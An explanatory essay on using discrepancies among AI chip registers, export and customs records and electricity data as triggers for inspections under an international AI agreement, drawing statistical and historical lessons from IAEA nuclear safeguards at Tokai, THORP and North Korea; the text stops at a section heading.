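# Chip and electricity accounting mismatches as grounds for AI inspections

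## How three sets of records could lead to an inspection

An international agreement to limit AI development would need a way to check that its parties keep to it. Several proposals would begin by tracking AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for training or running AI models in data centres. A party would report how many it owns and where they are, and inspectors would routinely visit the reported sites. The agreement would also need an escalation rule stating which evidence permits which more intrusive step. One candidate is a mismatch between the chips that a party reports, the chips that shipment and customs records list as delivered to it, and the electricity that its sites draw.

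Chips suit this kind of bookkeeping better than most other inputs to an AI system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the main resources by how specialised they are and how large a physical footprint they leave, and AI chips rank well on both. Electricity also leaves a large footprint but has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. It therefore makes sense to count chips and use electricity to check the count.

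A hypothetical state declares 100,000 AI chips at ten sites. Supplier and customs records list 112,000 chips delivered to it, and its electricity companies meter the power the ten sites draw. For simplicity, every chip in this example is an Nvidia H100, a widely used model. When a country owns several models, analysts convert the total into H100-equivalents, each representing the computing capacity of one H100.

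The state's own statement is called its declaration, and the difference of 12,000 chips is called a discrepancy, whatever its cause. Book inventory is the stock that should be present, calculated as opening stock plus receipts minus removals, and physical inventory is the stock counted on site. Nuclear inspectors call book inventory minus physical inventory "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Nobody has counted the chips in the invented state yet, so the discrepancy is between two sets of paperwork. An inspection would add a physical count.

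### Who keeps the records

The declaration would normally be a chip register. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and that the entry be updated after every sale. They think this could be done in under a year. They also describe a register of data centres, which might cover any site drawing more than 1 megawatt (MW), roughly the power that 1,000 H100s need. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose tracking chips from the factory onward and recording each one's serial number, past owners, declared use and transfers.

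A register of this kind records what owners report. An owner can falsify it by leaving out a site or a purchase, or make it inaccurate by forgetting to update it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want certified third parties to audit the larger facilities, and warn that a register without such checks may be merely symbolic.

Shipment records begin with the seller. In the United States, an exporter must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls, can read these filings, but the public cannot. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the filings record cumulative shipments, not the stock at a site today. A chip that arrived in 2024 and was resold abroad in 2025 still counts as delivered until someone matches it to a record of the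 resale.

The paper trail is also long. It can run from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers, any of whom might forge a document or hide behind a shell company. The importing country's customs service keeps its own figures, which can be compared with the exporting country's records of the same trade. Statisticians call these paired records mirror data. A forger then has to keep both sets of records consistent. Neither set covers domestically made chips, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists as a way around customs checks.

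Suppliers may come to hold a more current record of where chips are than export filings, which stop at delivery. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about how its advanced chips had reached China (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, 2026). Neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

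Electricity companies hold the third set of records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW around the clock. At that rate, the hypothetical state's 100,000 declared chips would need about 100 MW, and the 112,000 delivered chips about 112 MW. A reading near 112 MW at the ten sites would suggest that the extra 12,000 chips are running there, while a reading near 100 MW would suggest that they are elsewhere or switched off. Neither inference is reliable, because power draw also depends on how heavily the chips are used, and 112,000 lightly used chips can draw as much as 100,000 busy ones.

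An electricity meter also does not distinguish between kinds of computing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can all look like AI training if power is the only evidence. An owner can distort the electricity records by generating power off the grid, and an outside verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records at all.

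A national shortfall of 12,000 chips also does not show which building holds them. Export filings name buyers, which narrows the search to certain companies, but the chips may be at an eleventh site that appears on no list. If they were housed together without concealment, satellite images would probably reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such images still reveal most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, largely by their cooling equipment. If the chips were split among twelve buildings, each group of 1,000 would draw about 1 MW, and each building could pass for a hospital or a cold store both from above and on the electricity bill.

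### What each account exposes

A verifier can compare all three accounts without entering a building. The table shows what each account reveals about the chips' owner and, for contrast, what an inspector would see.

| Source of information | Who holds it | What it exposes | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Regulator | Number, ownership and location of chips | Owner |
| Shipment and customs records | Suppliers, carriers, customs offices | Suppliers, buyers, quantities and dates | Seller, reseller or buyer |
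| Electricity records | Electricity companies | Approximate size of a site and its pattern of use | Owner or electricity company |
| Inspector inside a data centre | Inspection body | Serial numbers, rack layout, security measures, possibly activity logs and training records | Owner, with staged equipment or doctored logs |

The bottom row is the one that worries AI companies. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors examine activity logs and records of large training runs as well as chip identifiers. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish a list of chips from declarations of how their owner uses them. Those declarations would contain algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are a company's most valuable property. A list of chips and sites is much less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use it as a list of military targets, but the United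 States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

The argument for calling accounting triggers objective and non-intrusive is that the parties can agree on a number in advance and redo the subtraction themselves, and no government has to reveal secret intelligence to raise a concern.

Calling this method objective and unobtrusive is a little generous. The subtraction is objective, but someone has to choose which shipments to count and how large a remainder matters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even the location or capacity of computing sites could reveal strategically sensitive information. Collecting electricity data is unobtrusive only if the state hands them over, and Wasil and colleagues also consider getting grid data through espionage. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents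 as "not invasive" but low in effectiveness, and on-site inspections as "invasive" but high in effectiveness.

### From a query to a full inspection

The mildest response to the missing 12,000 chips is to ask the state for an explanation, which may be innocent. Some chips may be in transit or in a warehouse, recorded as delivered but not yet in a data centre. Others may have been re-exported. Some will have failed, and each replacement adds to deliveries while the broken chip drops out of the declaration. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, roughly 500 of 112,000 chips would be replaced each year, so failures alone would take more than two decades to create the gap.

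The state then submits a corrected declaration. Suppose it says that 7,000 chips are in a port warehouse, that it re-exported 3,000, and that 1,000 failed over two years. The verifier can check each claim against warehouse receipts, the foreign buyer's customs records and the supplier's record of returns. If the records confirm all three claims, only 1,000 chips remain unexplained.

A limited visit would settle a particular point, such as whether the warehouse contains 7,000 chips. Inspectors might check the serial numbers of a random sample and switch some of the chips on, since non-working replicas with copied labels can be substituted for missing equipment. An inspector can do part of this remotely through a video walkthrough, telling staff where to point the camera.

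A full inspection goes further and includes equipment databases, logs and interviews with staff. Existing treaties allow two kinds of exceptional access like this. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors can carry out a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections, when existing information is inadequate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party that suspects a violation request a challenge inspection at another party's site.

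Baker and colleagues propose a similar series of escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The first steps are requests for clarification and a focused investigation of the suspect organisation or site, followed by verification methods more intrusive than the agreement normally allows. Further steps include temporary shutdowns of AI computing and partial penalties. The partial penalties are meant to deter a party from building up a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. They give no quantities for any step.

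That omission is common. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the verification and enforcement methods in eight proposals, including a draft treaty. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, six include challenge inspections, and five include monitoring of power consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of what triggers a response to a detected violation to a separate line of research. Wasil and colleagues come close to defining a trigger when they write that a surge in chip imports "far exceeding" the known needs of declared facilities would indicate non-compliance, but they give no figure for how large the excess must be.

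### How often a flag would be right

A figure is hard to choose without knowing how often mismatches have innocent causes. Three quantities matter. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that a test flags. The detection probability is the share of violations of a stated size that the test flags. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that are violations.

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites, 5 of which are in violation. It tests each site by comparing records, and the test has a 90% chance of flagging a site in violation and a 5% chance of flagging a compliant one.

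- Compliant sites flagged: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75, or about 50.
- Violators flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5, so 4 or 5.
- Share of flags that are right: 4.5 ÷ (49.75 + 4.5) = 0.083, or about 8%.

About eleven flags in twelve therefore fall on compliant sites, even though the test sounds accurate, because compliant sites outnumber violators by 199 to 1. A flag still raises the chance that a given site is in violation from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 12. That is ample reason to send a letter, but weak grounds for demanding entry to a building full of trade secrets.

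Better detection would barely help, since only 9% of flags would be correct even if the test caught every violator. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 31%, and cutting it to about 0.45% would raise it to half. The verifier can lower the rate by ignoring small discrepancies, but a violator can then avoid being flagged by keeping its diversions small.

The other remedy is for the verifier to apply a second test to the flagged sites alone. If it has the same error rates as the first, about 2.5 compliant sites and 4 violators remain flagged, and 62% of those flags are right. This works only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, but errors in the accounts described above may share a cause. Chips waiting in a warehouse, for example, are absent from the register of installed chips and draw almost no power, so for the same innocent reason the register and the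 electricity meter would both suggest fewer chips than the customs figure.

The 5% in this example is an assumption. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings lead to false detections of AI training, and argues that researchers must establish those error rates before regulators base decisions on the readings.

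## Nuclear plants: when a shortfall becomes an alarm

Nuclear inspectors have worked with published error rates for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies mainly on bookkeeping to check that states do not divert material from civil nuclear plants to weapons. Plant operators measure the uranium and plutonium they hold, states report the figures, and inspectors take their own measurements. The IAEA chooses in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate, and that choice determines how large a shortfall must be to count as a warning.

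### The balance and its error

An operator closes a plant's books, usually once a year, by measuring everything on site. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for with an equation that amounts to this:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, and the closing stock is the physical inventory. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If staff find only 560 kg, MUF is 40 kg. A negative MUF means an apparent gain.

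The missing 40 kg may be a measurement error. Staff can't directly weigh plutonium dissolved in a tank of acid, so they measure the volume of the liquid, and a laboratory measures the plutonium concentration in a small sample. Both figures are slightly off. Part of the error is random and shrinks as staff repeat the measurement. The rest is systematic, like the error of a scale that always reads 0.5% high, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

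The standard error of MUF, written σ, shows how far the calculated figure typically strays from the true loss. If the errors in the four terms are independent, they combine as follows:

σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²removals + σ²closing)

The IAEA publishes the standard error it expects for each type of plant, as a share of the material in the balance. It expects 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% for a factory that makes plutonium fuel, and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. It expects 25% for a waste store. These values date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience at the time.

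### Setting the threshold

If measurement errors follow a normal distribution (bell curve), a plant that has lost nothing will report MUFs scattered around zero, and 5% of them will exceed 1.645σ. An inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore sets the alarm at 1.645σ.

A real loss equal to the threshold would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the MUF below the threshold as above it. To be caught 95% of the time, a loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ.

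- Alarm threshold: 1.645σ
- Loss with a 95% detection probability: 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A lower false-alarm rate raises both the alarm threshold and the smallest loss that can be reliably detected. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary put the usual rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. At 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33σ and the detectable loss to 3.97σ. The IAEA keeps the rate low because inspectors have to investigate every false alarm.

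American regulators use the same logic for domestic plants. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an alarm threshold as a quantity calculated in advance from the required detection probability and the standard deviation of the test, and crossing it triggers a response.

### A bomb's worth of plutonium in a large plant

"Significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the amount it most wants to detect. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Under the 2001 rules, inspectors normally aimed to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. The 8 kg figure may be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a weapon needs 1 to 6 kg, depending on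 the size of the explosion and the skill of the designers.

A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1% error and one balance a year, the numbers are:

- Standard error: 8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kg
- Alarm threshold: 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg
- Loss with a 95% detection probability: 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

Taking 8 kg from this plant would shift the MUF by a tenth of a standard error. The alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

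Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports Miller's estimate of 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at plants of this size.

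Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, returned to the question 15 years later and found that the IAEA still expected an error of 1%. The 2022 glossary gives the same figure. A modern plant may do better than this standard from the 1970s, but to detect an 8 kg loss reliably in an annual balance, it would need an error near 0.03%, about 33 times smaller.

The IAEA once used the 3.29σ formula to set a more modest target, based on what instruments could detect. According to Lyman, it has apparently dropped that target. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide embarrassing results.

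Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as the public has done at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001. At a plant this large, that would achieve little, because the measurements are too imprecise to reliably reveal an 8 kg loss. Even if inspectors set the alarm threshold at zero, which would raise an alarm over half of all balances where no material was missing, they would detect such a loss only 54% of the time.

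### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

Operators can also measure and balance their material more than once a year, so that less of it passes through the plant between measurements. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, write that large plants need frequent balances to meet the IAEA's deadlines. In the example above, about 154 kg of plutonium passes through each week. A 1% error on that is 1.5 kg, and a loss of about 5 kg would have a 95% chance of detection. Miller likewise found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of 8 kg.

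Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, since staff must clean out the equipment, measure the contents and reconcile the figures. Near-real-time accountancy avoids shutting the plant down by estimating how much material is inside the equipment while it runs. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) mentions this method as a possible answer to automation, which makes material harder for inspectors to reach. However, the estimates add their own error, which the 5 kg figure does not include.

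Slow theft is harder to detect, because someone who removes 8 kg over a year takes only about 0.15 kg a week, far less than the weekly error. Inspectors can add the weekly balances together, but the benefit depends on the kind of error. If all of it were random, the 52 weekly errors would partly cancel, leaving a standard error of about 11 kg for the year, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 37 kg. If all of it were systematic, the weekly errors would add up to 80 kg again. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At a rate of 5% per weekly test, a plant with no missing material would have two or three a year.

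The IAEA uses seals and cameras to complement accounting, which its safeguards agreements treat as the fundamental measure. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera can record someone carrying it away, even if staff measured the contents imprecisely. Neither can correct a wrong figure for what went into the container.

All these methods work best when the operator helps. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed the Rokkasho safeguards, who credited the safeguards' success mainly to "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Inspectors could hardly count on such cooperation from a state that was diverting plutonium.

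### What the IAEA does with a discrepancy

If nobody can find an innocent cause for a discrepancy, IAEA inspectors may conclude that material is missing. The agency also has a more serious category, called an anomaly, for unusual conditions that might result from diversion or that prevent it from reaching a conclusion about a state.

In 2001 the IAEA classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. The 2022 edition refers instead to a "significant inventory difference" found by evaluating the balance. The newer wording suits large plants better. In the example above, measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of 8 kg or more in 46% of years, so a fixed limit of 8 kg would often put an honest operator under suspicion.

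An alarm does not immediately lead to extraordinary access. Inspectors may already examine possible causes of MUF during routine inspections. The IAEA can consult the state about a special inspection only if the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are inadequate. Lyman complains that the agency has been reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, and that some have stayed open for years.

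### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

One of those long disputes concerned a plant at Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks and corners. By 1994, according to Lyman, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, or more than eight significant quantities.

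PNC had worked with Los Alamos on a system to measure the plutonium without dismantling the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. The measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity with 95% confidence. It asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it directly, but PNC resisted.

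The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in 1994, and PNC then agreed to shut the plant. The company spent $100 million to remove and clean old gloveboxes and install new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF had fallen below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the equipment, as PNC believed, but establishing this took more than two years after the disclosure. The amount still unaccounted for could have exceeded one significant quantity.

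### A 25-year difference at the Tokai reprocessing plant

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different problem. The shipper estimates how much plutonium is in the used fuel, and the plant measures it only after dissolving the fuel. The IAEA calls the gap between the two figures a shipper/receiver difference. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that these differences had added up to 206 kg since the plant opened in 1977, which was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed.

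A few months later Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which turns some plutonium into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is particularly hard to measure.

The revised figure of 59 kg is less than 1% of the total, around the size of the error that the IAEA expects at such a plant, but it is also enough for seven bombs by the IAEA's own measure. The accounts alone cannot show whether the 59 kg ever existed. Japan's explanation came about 25 years after the plant opened, which made it harder to check.

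### The leak at THORP

At Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield, material really was missing from where it should have been, because a pipe had begun to leak before 28 August 2004. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the pipe probably broke from metal fatigue, because the tank it fed swayed whenever staff stirred the contents.

The accounts showed several warning signs. According to a US Department of Energy bulletin, a shipper/receiver difference fell slightly outside the expected range in July and August 2004, but safeguards staff were not concerned. Modern Power Systems reported that first reading as 0.59%, against a normal margin of ±0.45%. In March 2005 the difference reached 3%, almost seven times the margin. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff blamed the complexity of the batch they were processing and carried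 on. On 13 April they recorded 3.9%, and the next day 9%. By 18 April they had calculated that liquid was escaping, and the plant shut down.

Other ways of detecting the leak failed too. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the gauge that should have shown liquid collecting beneath the pipe was stuck, and that its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when staff reset it. Samples from the floor of the cell had contained uranium, but operators did not respond properly. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, the company learned of the leak on 20 April, at least eight months after it began.

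By then, 83,000 litres of liquid had escaped into a steel-lined concrete cell. The liquid contained 22,000 kg of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, according to the safety regulator's findings in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. That much plutonium is 20 significant quantities. A camera showed all of the material on the floor of the cell, which nobody could enter, so the cause of the shortfall had nothing to do with weapons.

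THORP is evidence both for and against using accounting as an alarm. The accounts revealed a loss that the leak detector had missed, and the March reading was far too large to dismiss as ordinary measurement error. But crossing the threshold had no effect until someone believed the reading. The delay is harder to excuse because the plant's owner and European inspectors had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there.

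These cases became known through a public dispute, an official disclosure and an accident, so they provide little evidence of how often discrepancies are innocent. They do show that explaining a discrepancy can take a long time. Even when the operator has a plausible account of where the material went, an inspector may need to dismantle equipment to confirm it.

### From bulk material to counted items

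The IAEA applies its statistical test of MUF only to bulk material, such as liquids and powders, which operators must measure. Items are single objects with their own identities, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor, and staff can count them without measuring the plutonium inside each one. Where a plant handles only items, the IAEA says MUF should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, perhaps just a bookkeeping mistake, and inspectors should investigate it.

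AI chips are items that inspectors can count individually. If supplier records list 112,000 chips and inspectors count 100,000, instrument error cannot explain the other 12,000. The alarm threshold of 1.645σ does not directly apply here, because σ describes the errors of measuring instruments and a careful count has almost no error.

The records can still be wrong, for instance because staff entered a shipment twice, but such errors do not follow a bell curve. One lost document might create a discrepancy of 3,000 chips, while hundreds of other entries contain no mistake. A verifier could choose a false-alarm rate, as in nuclear safeguards, but would have to base the threshold on experience with chip records. For a 5% rate, it would audit compliant owners, record the discrepancies that remained after routine corrections, and set the threshold at a level that only 5% of them exceeded.

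The electricity account is different because a verifier must estimate the number of chips from a power reading, and that estimate has a measurement error, like the estimate of plutonium in a tank. If the standard error were 10%, then for 100,000 chips σ would be 10,000, the alarm threshold would be 16,450 chips, and a difference would have to reach 32,900 chips to have a 95% chance of detection. A hidden group of 12,000 chips would usually go unnoticed, even if it ran at the declared sites.

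### Substitution and false removals

At a bulk plant, a thief can leave the shortfall in the books and hope that inspectors mistake it for measurement error, a method the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Counting chips prevents this because counts contain little error.

A plant operator can instead falsify the books. One way is to record material as present after removing it, which the IAEA calls diversion into D. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's, so inspectors can detect this diversion only by taking their own measurements. A chip owner could do the same by filling racks with dummies. A plant operator can also overstate the amount sent to waste so that the books balance. A chip owner could likewise report working chips as broken and scrapped, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips or proof of their destruction.

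Inspectors do not have to test every item to find dummies. The IAEA calculates the size of a random sample with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones (a separate use of the letter), and β is the chance of missing them all. The formula assumes that the test recognises every false item that inspectors pick. The IAEA treats a 90% detection probability as high. At that probability β is 0.1, and the sample sizes for 100,000 declared chips are as follows.

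| Dummy or missing chips among 100,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,277 |
| 10 | 20,568 |

The inspection effort needed depends heavily on the smallest violation that matters. The IAEA expresses this as a number of items, which it calculates by dividing its significant quantity by the amount of material in each item. It set the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium based on what a bomb requires, whether or not instruments could detect such a loss. An AI agreement would need a comparable figure based on how many chips a prohibited project requires, and would have to revise it as chips and training methods improved.

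Owners could also move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA faces this problem with fuel and calls it borrowing. It responds by inspecting several plants at once or arriving at short notice on random dates. Serial numbers would make borrowed chips easier to recognise, if inspectors could trust them.

### Hidden receipts

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states. From 1993, it strengthened its efforts to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

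One of the IAEA's routine checks, transit matching, would work well for chips. The IAEA pairs the shipments that one plant or state reports with the receipts that another reports. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks for any further information it needs. Serial numbers would let a verifier do this chip by chip, and an unmatched shipment would at least identify a buyer to question. Like customs records, the method misses domestically made chips, as well as smuggled chips that neither side reports.

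Nuclear accounts also narrow the search better than national chip totals. The IAEA calculates MUF separately for each material balance area, a defined part of a plant or a group of locations, so inspectors know which area a discrepancy comes from and can usually already visit it. A verifier who found a national gap of 12,000 chips would need further evidence to justify entering a particular building.

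## North Korea, 1992–93: a mismatch that led to a demand for access

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded entry to two undeclared sites in North Korea, mainly because North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the IAEA's own laboratory measurements. A month later North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections.

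### The declaration and the samples

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. In May it submitted an initial report of its nuclear material. According to Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, it declared that 86 broken fuel rods had contained about 90 grams of plutonium, of which its technicians had separated 62 grams. Officials said the technicians had done this in a single processing run in 1990 at the Radiochemical Laboratory, an unfinished plant at Yongbyon. They also mentioned separating a few grams elsewhere in the 1970s, using fuel from a Russian-supplied research reactor. The 90 grams amounted to about 1% of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

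Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant's gloveboxes to collect traces. North Korea readily allowed this. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, former IAEA officials recall that the North Koreans did not know how much inspectors could learn from such traces. The IAEA had only recently begun using the technique, in Iraq.

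Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes three conflicts between the samples and the declaration. One concerned dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the age of the separated plutonium:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1

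In a sample from mid-1992, plutonium separated a year earlier would contain about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. The figure would be about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. The IAEA concluded from the glovebox traces that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The mixture of isotopes in the plutonium also conflicted with North Korea's account. The share of one isotope, plutonium-240, rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same rods, the plutonium in both should have had the same share. The shares differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and so would have yielded more plutonium.

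In a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993), IAEA director general Hans Blix compared North Korea's declared plutonium and declared waste to two gloves that did not match, which meant there had to be two more. The waste implied some undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium implied some undeclared waste.

In North Korea, the evidence was the composition of the material, rather than a shortfall like those at Tokai and THORP. The IAEA did not accuse the country of having less plutonium than its books showed, so calculating MUF would not have exposed the problem.

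### Why the explanations failed

Blix told the Security Council that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. It had already resolved some minor inconsistencies in North Korea's report. His account suggests that most discrepancies in nuclear declarations are innocent, though he gave no figures.

North Korea offered innocent explanations for the larger inconsistencies too. It said waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, which would change the isotope proportions. It also said the IAEA had misjudged the irradiation of the fuel by failing to allow for variations between rods. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies might disappear if they accepted North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor.

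Old waste in a tank could not account for the glovebox traces with separation dates of 1989 and 1991, because staff handled freshly purified plutonium in those boxes at the end of the process. North Korea provided few operating records that might have supported its version. Each of its explanations dealt with at most one measurement, and none reconciled all the samples with a single campaign.

### Information that is "not adequate"

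The IAEA could ask for more access without proving a violation. North Korea's safeguards agreement followed the IAEA's model, INFCIRC/153, which sets the standard for special inspections in paragraph 73. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the North Korean version, which permits a special inspection if the IAEA considers that the information from the state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". That information includes the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections.

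The standard sets no minimum quantity of missing material. An unexplained discrepancy of a few grams could meet it, while a much larger one with a convincing explanation might not. This makes the rule flexible, but it also lets the state argue that the IAEA has judged its explanations unfairly.

Under paragraph 77, the IAEA must then consult the state at once, and it can get access to additional locations only if the state agrees. Inspectors cannot force their way in at any stage, but disputes can go to arbitration or to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body of member states. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without waiting for an arbitrator. After giving the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, the Board can also report to the Security Council that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been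 diverted.

In 2008 the IAEA's then director general said, when discussing Syria, that countries are innocent until proven guilty. In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (2009), Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt object that safeguards agreements set no such standard. They argue that a state can prevent anyone from proving its guilt by keeping inspectors out, whereas a criminal suspect cannot end a police investigation by refusing to cooperate.

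The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreements, makes access easier. It lets inspectors visit a location to resolve an inconsistency in the state's declaration without first calling all the available information inadequate. The IAEA may not use these visits to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", according to the text in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. A state can also decline the Protocol or stop applying it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to make such visits there since.

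### From questions to a refusal

About seven months passed between the first inconsistencies, in July 1992, and the formal demand. During that time the IAEA took more samples and asked for operating records and explanations. In September its officials briefly visited two undeclared sites at Yongbyon under a standing invitation from North Korea. They found that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other they saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control.

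At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, Blix asked to revisit the building, visit another site nearby, and take samples from both. He presented this as a request under the earlier invitation, because the IAEA thought an informal visit would be less dramatic and easier for North Korea to accept. North Korea did not agree, and in January 1993 Blix invoked the articles on special inspections. A delegation travelled to Pyongyang that month, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks discussing the inconsistencies.

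North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, and that it could not then ignore evidence about the sites, including satellite images of apparent waste stores. Although the IAEA's reason to search came from accounting evidence, it used foreign intelligence to decide where to search, which gave North Korea grounds to call the inspection espionage. A verifier with an unexplained gap in a country's chip total could face the same objection if it relied on a rival government's information to choose which building to inspect.

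On 9 February Blix formally requested historical records, information about waste, and access to the two sites for sampling. The request came with a list of the main inconsistencies. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was essential and urgent, and told Blix to report back within a month.

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors while the United States and South Korea were holding joint military exercises. Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It called the inspection an attack on its sovereignty and warned that opening one military site would lead to demands for another. Blix answered that withdrawal required three months' notice, so the safeguards agreement still applied, and offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could work effectively.

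North Korea continued to refuse access. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. According to the IAEA report, the finding rested on that refusal. The Board said the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted plutonium to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had done so.

### Grams or kilograms

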